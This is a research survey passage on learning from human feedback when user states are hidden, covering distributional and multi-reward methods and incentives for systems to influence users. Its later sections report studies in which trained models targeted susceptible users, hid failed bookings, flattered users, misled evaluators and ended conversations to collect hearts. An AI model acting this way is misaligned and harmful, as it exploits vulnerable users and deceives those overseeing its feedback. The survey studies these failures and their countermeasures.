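Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, separate three possible causes of disagreement in the data: lasting differences between people, random variation, and cases where people have no preference but must pick something. For a given question, let m be the probability that a person picks the first option minus the probability that they pick the second. The average of m over people is μ, and the variance of m is τ, which measures lasting disagreement. A share α of responses would be ties or refusals if the form allowed them. In their model, people forced to choose in these cases pick each option with probability 1/2.

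Anonymous forced choices reveal only μ. If the answers split evenly, no test on these data can show whether everyone answers at random (τ = 0, α = 0), there are two camps with firm opinions (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody has a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). The developer should average out the noise in the first case, personalise in the second, and ask for more detail in the third.

Letting people abstain identifies α. Asking the same person twice identifies τ, because

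$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

When the hidden state is a mood, the estimate of τ depends on when the question is repeated. If the video service asks the same question twice in one evening, a truthful user gives the same answer both times, whereas answers from two unrelated evenings differ 48% of the time. These rates give τ = 0.96, so the service can tell that something hidden drives the choices. If it waits until the user's mood is independent of the first evening, the repeated answers also differ 48% of the time, so the formula gives τ = 0 and the mood looks like noise. But users asked twice in one evening may remember their first answer and repeat it, which breaks the formula's assumption that only the lasting type connects the two answers.

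The guarantees also require a lot of data. Suppose there is one question, α and τ each differ by 0.1 from the thresholds for action, and the developer wants to choose the right action with 95% probability. The bounds of Saravanan and colleagues require about 61,000 single answers, 15,000 repeated pairs and 960 answers with the option to abstain. Their simulations used far less data, with 512 single answers and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds per question. In those simulations, only the combination of all three kinds reliably recovered the right action.

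Asking people to rank more than two responses is another way to get more information. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that when preferences differ in unrecorded ways, learning them requires *ternary preferences*, which involve three responses, rather than binary comparisons. For example, in one population, half the people rank a clip first, a comedy second and a documentary third, and the other half rank them in reverse. In another, half rank the comedy first, the clip second and the documentary third, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so anonymous comparisons can't distinguish the two populations, but full rankings would.

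*Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) finds a similar benefit in a model of a single chooser. In that model, an observer can identify the chooser's preferences by seeing how adding a third option changes the choice between two others.

A ranking of three options contains three comparisons from one person at one moment, so developers don't have to find the same user again or hope that the user's mood hasn't changed. But even complete rankings leave out how strong each preference is, so they couldn't show whether a truthful, rested user valued the documentary at 1 or at 3.

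### Predicting a distribution of values

*Distributional preference learning* (DPL), from Siththaranjan and colleagues, needs neither repeats nor user IDs. It replaces each option's single score with a probability distribution over possible values. One version fits a normal distribution with mean $\mu_a$ and standard deviation $\sigma_a$ to each option a, so that a beats b with probability

$$p(a,b) = \Phi\big(d/s\big), \qquad d = \mu_a - \mu_b, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2$$

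where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Another version, called categorical, divides the range of values into evenly spaced levels and gives each a probability. The spread is supposed to represent hidden context and not a shortage of data, so it need not shrink as more comparisons arrive.

As a measure of hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues use the proportion of variation in value that the options themselves account for:

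$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu_a] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_a^2]}$$

They tested this on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which annotators judged some chatbot replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful replies, so reward models could apply the right criterion without a label for it. In the terms of the observability assumption, the observed state largely revealed the hidden variable. To hide the criterion, they had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite one.

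With the normal version of DPL, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness alone, 0.77 for harmlessness alone and 0.53 for the combined data. With the categorical version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the objectives lowered r² in both versions, but the normal version had the same r² on the combined data as the categorical version had on harmlessness alone. An r² is therefore hard to interpret without a comparable dataset whose objective is known.

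The distributions can also affect what the system does. Siththaranjan and colleagues looked at *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful replies. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of these prompts. Categorical DPL preferred it for 32.1% when it compared average values, but for only 13.4% when it compared values near the bottom of each distribution (the 1% quantile). A helpful but harmful reply gets high values by one criterion and low ones by the other, so its distribution is wide and its bottom end is low. Categorical DPL's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

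That kind of caution is better suited to avoiding harmful replies than to choosing entertainment. If DPL had learned the exact means and variances for the two videos, a rule that compares the low ends of normal distributions would show the clip every evening and earn 0.6, because the documentary's values vary three times as much as the clip's.

Comparisons between these two videos couldn't reveal those distributions, because the data contain only one number, the clip's 60% win rate, and many pairs of means and variances produce it. With more options, the assumed shape of the distributions can make up for some of the missing information. In a synthetic test with a range of options, DPL correctly gave a wide spread to those that depended on a hidden coin toss. But the impossibility result for anonymous comparisons still applies, so if the assumed shape is wrong, the averages may be wrong too.

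### Reward models with a variable for the user

A reward model can instead include a hidden variable z for each user, or for each session, and have a score r(y, z) for response y. If a person chose $y_i$ over $y_i'$ in a series of comparisons, the probability of all those choices together is

$$\sum_z P(z) \prod_i \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_i, z) - r(y_i', z))}}$$

The product is inside the sum because the same z applies to all of that person's choices, which is why repeated feedback helps separate the types. If each person contributes only one comparison, the product has one factor and the data again provide only an overall win rate for each pair.

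*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes versions of DPO, including one by Chidambaram and colleagues, that infer such types and train a policy for each. These versions use expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and using those estimates to improve the policies.

At deployment, the system infers z from the user's choices so far. If the video service's user follows the Bradley-Terry rule, picking the documentary in one comparison tonight lowers the probability that they are tired from 60% to 30%, while picking the clip raises it to 96%.

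This works for lasting tastes if a service can link a user's feedback over time. For moods, all the comparisons used to infer one value of z have to come from the same mood, so the model needs a separate z for each session and several comparisons per session. A thumbs-up given once a month, with no user ID, isn't enough for either.

### Keeping several reward functions

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) point out that DPL does not record who holds which preference. It might show that the clip is worth 0 or 1 and the documentary 0 or 3, but not that the clip is worth more exactly when the documentary is worth less. This matters most for sequences of actions, where choosing well depends on whether two good outcomes benefit the same person or different people.

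Their method, POPL, learns a set of complete reward functions or policies. It treats each recorded preference as a test, which a candidate passes if it ranks the two options in the same order as the person did. The algorithm then repeats the following steps:

- put the preferences in random order;
- go through them one at a time and keep only the candidates that pass, unless none does, in which case all of them stay;
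- stop when one candidate remains or the preferences run out, and select a survivor;
- after enough selections, add random noise to the selected candidates and start again.

A preference early in the order can eliminate candidate reward functions that satisfy a later, conflicting preference. Because the order changes each time, different groups' reward functions survive. The method aims for *Pareto-optimal* candidates, meaning that no other candidate does at least as well on every preference and better on at least one. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that if people answer without error, the best policy for each hidden group is Pareto-optimal by their definition. If people make errors, a candidate may survive because it satisfies a mistaken answer.

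In a simple environment where half the annotators wanted an agent to use the upper door and half the lower one, POPL found a policy for each group without group labels. A baseline that trained several policies in the ordinary way found only one. On the jailbreak data, POPL's average score was higher for the harmful reply 17.6% of the time, and its 10th-percentile score was higher for that reply 15.0% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was close to DPL's. POPL uses random changes instead of gradients, and in the language-model test it adjusted only the last layer of an existing reward model.

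POPL can learn a set of reward functions without repeated feedback, but it needs repeated feedback to choose among them. In one synthetic test, the researchers chose a reward function for each group using preferences from that group alone, equal in number to 2% of the training set. For the video service, POPL might produce one reward function that scores the clip higher and another that scores the documentary higher. Together they would describe the user more accurately than a single gap of 0.41, but the service would still have to find out which one applies tonight.

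### Asking when the answer would change the action

The service could act on its belief about θ and ask the user when that belief isn't good enough. This is the idea behind *assistance games*, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows. The machine can learn about the reward function from what the person does or says, and delaying an action to learn more may be worthwhile.

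Suppose the service can ask "Are you tired?" and get a truthful answer before it picks a video. If it believes that the user is tired with probability p, the clip is worth p on average and the documentary 3(1 − p). Knowing the answer lets the service earn p + 3(1 − p), so the question adds

$$\big[p + 3(1-p)\big] - \max\big(p,\; 3(1-p)\big) = \min\big(p,\; 3(1-p)\big)$$

Asking is most valuable at p = 0.75, where the two videos are equally good, rather than at p = 0.5, where the service is most uncertain about the user's state. Asking is worth 0.6 after a late opening, which gives p = 0.8, but only 0.3 after an early one. If the annoyance from each question subtracts 0.4, the best policy is to ask only after late openings. This yields 1.44 an evening, compared with 1.40 for always asking and 1.32 for never asking.

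*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) applies this principle to robots. A hidden vector ω describes how a person wants a task done, such as which lane and following distance they prefer when driving. The robot learns in advance how good each action would be for many values of ω. While it operates, it keeps a probability distribution over ω. For each pair of actions it could ask the person to compare, it calculates how much the answer would improve its next action on average. It asks about the best pair only if that improvement exceeds a set threshold.

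In a driving simulator, this method scored higher than one that asked questions when the value of the best action was uncertain, and it needed fewer of them. People who tried it also preferred its questions and driving to those of the alternatives. To keep the calculation manageable, the method estimates the value of each question as if it were the last.

The robot has to know beforehand how rewards depend on ω, whereas a service whose reward model mixes hidden states has not yet learned $R_\theta$. Asking users whether they are tired can also help the service learn it. If the service records the user's answer before the user judges a video, the answer becomes part of s, and the service no longer has to mix judgements made when tired with those made when rested. One answer per session may be enough, and the service can combine answers from different people if they value the videos in the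 same way when tired. This still depends on users knowing that they are tired, and on the service asking about tiredness rather than something else on their minds.

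## Incentives to influence users, with and without observability

A system may learn to manipulate a user even if it can't observe the user's cognitive state, θ. Training on feedback only requires trying different actions and repeating those that get better reactions, and some of those actions may work by changing θ. Whether hiding θ protects users depends on which part of the system can't observe it and on how much users differ in susceptibility.

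### Bob and the conspiracy content

The example of Bob, from Carroll and colleagues, is small enough to work out by hand. At each step the system either exposes Bob to conspiracy content or does nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's cognitive state | Do nothing | Expose him |
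|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts in his natural state and the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step as Bob judges it at the time. Over two steps, exposing him at every step earns −100 + 100 = 0, while leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps, exposure earns 100 and leaving him alone earns 30. Over ten steps, the totals are 800 and 100. If the interaction never ends and rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, exposure earns more whenever γ is above 0.55.

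An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every optimal policy changes how the person's cognitive state evolves, compared with the system doing nothing. Real-time reward creates one here when there are three or more steps. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for problems in which θ can change only once. Real-time reward creates an influence incentive over a long enough horizon if the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than under any policy that avoids it.

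A system can have an incentive to influence someone who wouldn't welcome it even afterwards. In another of their examples, a person in the first state scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the second state, the scores are 25 and 20. The person prefers to be left alone in both states but gives higher scores to everything in the second. Over two steps, leaving the person alone gives a total of 10, while influencing them into the second state and then leaving them alone gives 25. An assistant trained on ratings could similarly get higher ratings by putting people in a generous mood, even if they would rather it didn't.

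Other choices of whose judgement counts have their own problems. Under final reward, the system exposes Bob even if there is only one step, because he is already a conspiracy theorist when his judgement counts. Initial reward protects him if he starts in his natural state, but if he was a conspiracy theorist when the developers learned his reward function, the system keeps exposing him and makes him a conspiracy theorist again if he loses interest.

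A system that optimizes for a person's initial preferences can also have an incentive to change those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that optimizes for his original ambition encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it, even though he then scores each step at −10.

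### Hiding the cognitive state

The best policy for Bob over ten steps is to expose him at every step, which requires no information about his θ. A system can find this policy by comparing the total feedback from trials with and without exposure. Carroll and colleagues note that incentives to influence users can remain when θ changes and is only partly observable.

Hiding θ from the reward model is different from hiding it from the policy. Suppose the developers fit a reward model to people's ratings and give it no record of earlier actions. It then has one score for exposure and one for doing nothing, each averaged over everyone who rated that action. If a share p of the ratings of each action come from conspiracy theorists, the two scores are

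$$\hat R(\text{expose}) = 200p - 100, \qquad \hat R(\text{nothing}) = 10 - 110p$$

If p is below about 35%, doing nothing scores higher, and the system leaves everyone alone however far ahead it plans. It gains nothing by changing Bob, because the change doesn't affect the score of any later step, so hiding θ does remove the influence incentive in this case. If p is above about 35%, the system exposes everyone, even when it plans only one step ahead. The next round of ratings then comes mostly from people it has converted, which raises p further.

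The protection therefore depends on who happened to give the ratings, and it is easy to lose. In this example, the system's previous action determines Bob's current state. If the developers add that action to the reward model's input, the observability assumption holds and the model can represent his real-time reward exactly. Planning over three steps then favours exposure again, for any value of p. A recommender that learns directly from users' clicks lacks this protection, because the clicks reflect each change in θ.

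### Recognising susceptible users

Not everyone would react as Bob does. Suppose that 2% of users do, while the other 98% never become conspiracy theorists and score every exposure at −100. Over ten steps, the average totals per user are:

| Policy | Average total |
|---|---|
| Do nothing for anyone | 100 |
| Expose everyone | −964 |
| Expose only the susceptible 2% | 114 |

If the system can't tell users apart and can't learn from their reactions along the way, it does best by leaving them all alone. It would do better by exposing everyone only if more than 61% of users were like Bob. If it knows who is susceptible, it gains by influencing them even when they are a small minority. Here observability makes susceptible users less safe, because the system can influence them without drawing objections from the others.

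The system doesn't need certainty about a user's susceptibility. Suppose a phrase in the user's profile appears for 80% of susceptible users and 0.5% of the rest. A user whose profile contains the phrase is susceptible with probability

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98 \times 0.005} \approx 0.77$$

This is above 61%, so exposing users with the phrase raises the total even though θ = f(s) is false. About 23% of the exposed users are not susceptible and dislike all of it.

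A system that starts with no such clue can also find out whether a user is susceptible by experiment. It exposes the user once and then does nothing for a step. A susceptible user scores that second step at −100, and anyone else scores it at 10. The system can then resume exposing susceptible users and leave the others alone. The test lowers the total score by 110 for each user who turns out not to be susceptible. Even if only 2% of users are susceptible, the test still raises the total score on average if the interaction lasts at least 67 steps. In a long interaction, the system's own attempts at influence can therefore reveal susceptibility that the observed state did not reveal at the start.

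### Simulated recommenders

In the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender observed only users' past choices, but reinforcement learning over a long horizon still drove the simulated users' preferences towards a single point. Some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, for instance because more content is available for them, so moving users towards those preferences increases engagement. A recommender that considered only the next choice had the same effect to a lesser degree.

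Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, likewise treats satisfaction and preference as hidden features that recommendations can change. He builds on a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which users became more polarised after seeing opposing political views. A simple learning algorithm learned to tamper with these users' preferences, though nobody had instructed it to polarise them.

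To measure such effects, the 2022 study uses an estimate of how preferences will change and a standard of comparison. The estimate comes from the network that infers preferences from past choices. To predict a new recommender's effects, the researchers let it choose the next list, use the network to simulate the user's choice, add both to the history and repeat. They can therefore examine the recommender's likely influence before anyone deploys it.

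The standard of comparison is a set of "safe" shifts, meaning changes that the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is the way preferences would change under a recommender that picks items at random, as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. If $u_t^{\pi}$ stands for the user's preferences under policy π, $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ for the preferences under the safe shift, and $x_t^{\pi}$ for the item chosen under π, the distance between the two is

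$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\pi} - (x_t^{\pi})^{\top} u_t^{\text{safe}}\right]$$

The first product is how much the user values the item after the recommender has shaped their preferences. The second is how much they would have valued it after a safe shift. If someone now values a video at 0.9 and would have valued it at 0.3 after a safe shift, that step adds 0.6 to the distance. A large total means the recommender mostly satisfies tastes it created.

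By the study's evaluation metric, the long-horizon recommender did 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which did 40% worse than a recommender trained with a penalty for departing from safe shifts. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. Evaluations based on estimated preferences tended to agree with those based on true preferences, so in this simulation the method worked without direct access to θ.

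The users followed a model of preference change that the researchers chose. A new recommender may produce histories unlike any in the training data, so the predictions are least reliable for the most unusual policies. Because no list of safe shifts is complete, the penalty also discourages changes that people might welcome, such as a new interest in jazz that they would never have developed from random recommendations.

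### Language models that target a minority

Williams and Carroll tested whether language models learn to single out susceptible users. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by language models. The researchers then trained it on the conversations with especially positive or negative ratings and repeated the process with the updated model. Their training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and doesn't require comparisons between pairs of replies.

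The conversations covered four kinds of situation and had 128,000 different starting points. Users discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings that failed without their knowledge, sought advice about risky decisions, or asked political questions. At first, the researchers made all users give ratings that rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage harmful wishes, hide failed bookings, play down risks and agree with extreme political opinions.

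In a further experiment, only some of the users in the personal-problems setting were exploitable. A short description of each user suggested either dependence on the assistant or independent judgement. The model singled out the exploitable users even when they made up only 2% of the total. It could also do this when the descriptions distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

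This result fits the calculation for Bob. Treating everyone alike would lose too many good ratings from the 98%, so treating the groups differently earns the highest total. However, the descriptions made the groups fairly easy to distinguish. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find and use such clues, but not how often real users provide them.

Averaging over all users is a poor way to detect this behaviour. On standard tests of flattery and toxic language, the models often scored no worse than before training, and their scores showed no difference when only 2% of users had been exploitable. The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either, because in it they nearly always described the harmful replies as good for the user.

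The countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely reporting success, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking.

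Williams and Carroll found similar increases in harmful behaviour with Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. The result is therefore less likely to be peculiar to one model, although this isn't an independent replication and the users were again simulated. They also cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct. That study supports the broader claim that training can lead models to exploit the people who give feedback, but it doesn't test whether models single out a vulnerable minority.

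In first-person feedback, the user judges the reply, and the user's own messages can reveal their particular weaknesses to the model. In third-person feedback, the model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share on average. This lack of observability gives annotators some protection against targeting, but not against flattery that works on most people.

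### What happened when Meta trained on hearts

Meta's experiment with heart reactions involved real users. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chat model, identical except for the weight that training gave to predicted hearts, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts:

| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Replies containing "bye" |
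|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the largest increase amounts to only 28 more per 100,000 replies. But the average score from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% with the smaller weight and 16% with the larger one.

People often gave hearts at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. After training on hearts, the models asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its goodbyes when the user carried on.

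A plausible explanation is that the heart reflects θ as well as the last reply. Someone who has got what they wanted and is about to leave may be in a grateful mood, and may give a heart partly for that reason. Training can then favour replies that end the conversation, or merely imitate an ending, without making the conversation more useful. But the study didn't measure users' moods, and the extra hearts could also have come from people who liked the more cheerful tone, the most visible change in the replies.

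The largest increases in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often say how they feel in these conversations, so the observed state may contain more information about θ than usual. But the increases could also have occurred without the model targeting anyone, because the same cheerful reply may please more people when they want company than when they want help with a spreadsheet. A test for targeting would have to compare how the model treats different users who make the same request.

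The experiment also couldn't show whether the influence was harmful. Hearts were associated with a higher chance that a new user would still be active in the second week, but people may return to an assistant because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from non-factual ones and sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

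In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably contributed to the problem along with other changes. Because these changes were made together, the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. It also doesn't show whether the model adapted its flattery to each user's susceptibility.

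### Shorter horizons

If influencing Bob benefits the system only after three steps, developers could make it plan just one step ahead. A one-step horizon prevents any influence that takes longer to carry out and removes the incentive for influence whose benefits arrive later. This is probably part of why the short-sighted recommender in the 2022 simulation changed preferences less than the long-horizon one.

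Some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but reduces people's trust in the service later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. Carroll and colleagues say YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Williams and Carroll produced harmful behaviour with conversations of only one or two turns. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable for harm to increase significantly, so this result reflects their training method more than the safety of long horizons.

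A system can also have a longer horizon than it appears to. Suppose a recommender predicts how long a user will stay if it shows a given video next, and always picks the video with the highest prediction. It chooses one video at a time, but the prediction covers the whole session. After deployment, the developers collect data from new sessions, update the predictions and repeat. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this cycle amounts to a standard reinforcement-learning procedure and converges on the policy that maximises session length. A system's horizon therefore depends on what it predicts as well as how many actions it plans.

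### Limits on influence

Developers could instead limit the influence directly. One way is to maximise real-time reward using only policies under which θ evolves exactly as it would if the system did nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing meets this condition. The condition also rules out beneficial change, such as a tutor making a student more curious about mathematics.

Carroll and colleagues propose a less restrictive test, which they call *unambiguous desirability*. A policy π passes if every cognitive state that could occur rates it at least as highly as inaction:

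$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing. In one example, a person can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both prefer either career to remaining stuck, as does the undecided person. A system may therefore encourage one of the careers. Bob's natural state rejects any exposure, so the test still allows only inaction in his case.

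The first limit requires developers to know how people's cognitive states θ would evolve with and without the system. The second requires $R_\theta$ for every state that could occur, including states a particular user has never been in. The observability assumption would help developers estimate these quantities from records, but the records wouldn't show what would have happened without the system. For that, developers would need a comparison group or a model of how θ changes.

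A cruder limit can rely on behaviour the service already records. In *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026) simulated a recommender with two parts. One earned a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost a point when they rejected it. The other earned a point when the user avoided content and lost a point for prolonged use. The simulated users differed in how much habit or planning governed their choices and in how addictive they found the content.

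A system built only for engagement led most simulated users who found the content addictive into compulsive use. Adding the second part reduced this, but many users eventually left the platform. When feedback from each interaction updated both parts, more users settled into moderate use, though compulsive use persisted under some difficult conditions.

A limit based on session length doesn't require the recommender to identify vulnerable users, so it reveals less about them and gives the system less to exploit. But session length is an unreliable guide to a user's state, as in the example of the two feeds with equally long sessions, and the limit would miss someone who is in a worse state after only ten minutes of content.

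### The same information for helping and targeting

When the video service could observe θ, the value of its choices rose from 1.32 to 1.8 an evening. When the conspiracy system could observe who was susceptible, its average total rose from 100 to 114. Both look like successful personalisation in the training data, because the system responds to differences between users and receives better feedback. A developer therefore can't tell from a higher reward whether the additional information has helped users or helped the system exploit them.

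The system's information about each user also makes harmful influence easier to detect. An auditor with access to it could keep a request the same, change only the description of the user, and compare the replies. Williams and Carroll compared nearly identical users in this way to show how one model's behaviour depended on the user's described character. Without user descriptions, an auditor would see mostly good behaviour and might dismiss the rest as random error. Tests must also resemble the training conversations, because other conversations may lack the cues that trigger the harmful replies.

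Slow changes are harder to detect because detecting them requires records of the same person over time. The 2022 method for recommenders starts from individual histories, even though its output can be a trend for the whole population. A service that removes user IDs from its ratings protects privacy, but it can no longer notice when someone who used to complain about flattery starts to reward it.

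The facts most useful for targeting users are often those they most want to keep private, such as an illness, a debt or a recent bereavement. An assistant that remembers a bereavement can avoid a thoughtless joke, but it can also learn that the user welcomes almost any reply that offers company. Leaving such facts out of memory, as Claude does by default with health information, limits both uses. The assistant can still draw inferences from the current conversation, where a lonely user may mention the loss again.

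Memory could also make targeting more individual. Williams and Carroll suggest that users might, perhaps unintentionally, train a model through their own feedback to behave harmfully only when it encounters their profile. They expect the problem to be worse if each user has a separately trained version of the model. Their experiments didn't test either arrangement, but the reasoning follows from the case of the 98%, because a model trained on one person's ratings isn't penalized when other people object.

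Developers can give different parts of the system different information. They could study influence using detailed records from people who have agreed to it, while the deployed policy receives only what it needs for the current request. An auditor would then have more information about θ than the system under examination. Limiting what the policy receives reduces the opportunities for targeting and the amount of private data in everyday use, but it also gives up some useful personalisation. The volunteers would also have to include enough susceptible people. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random panel of 100 has a 13% chance of including none.
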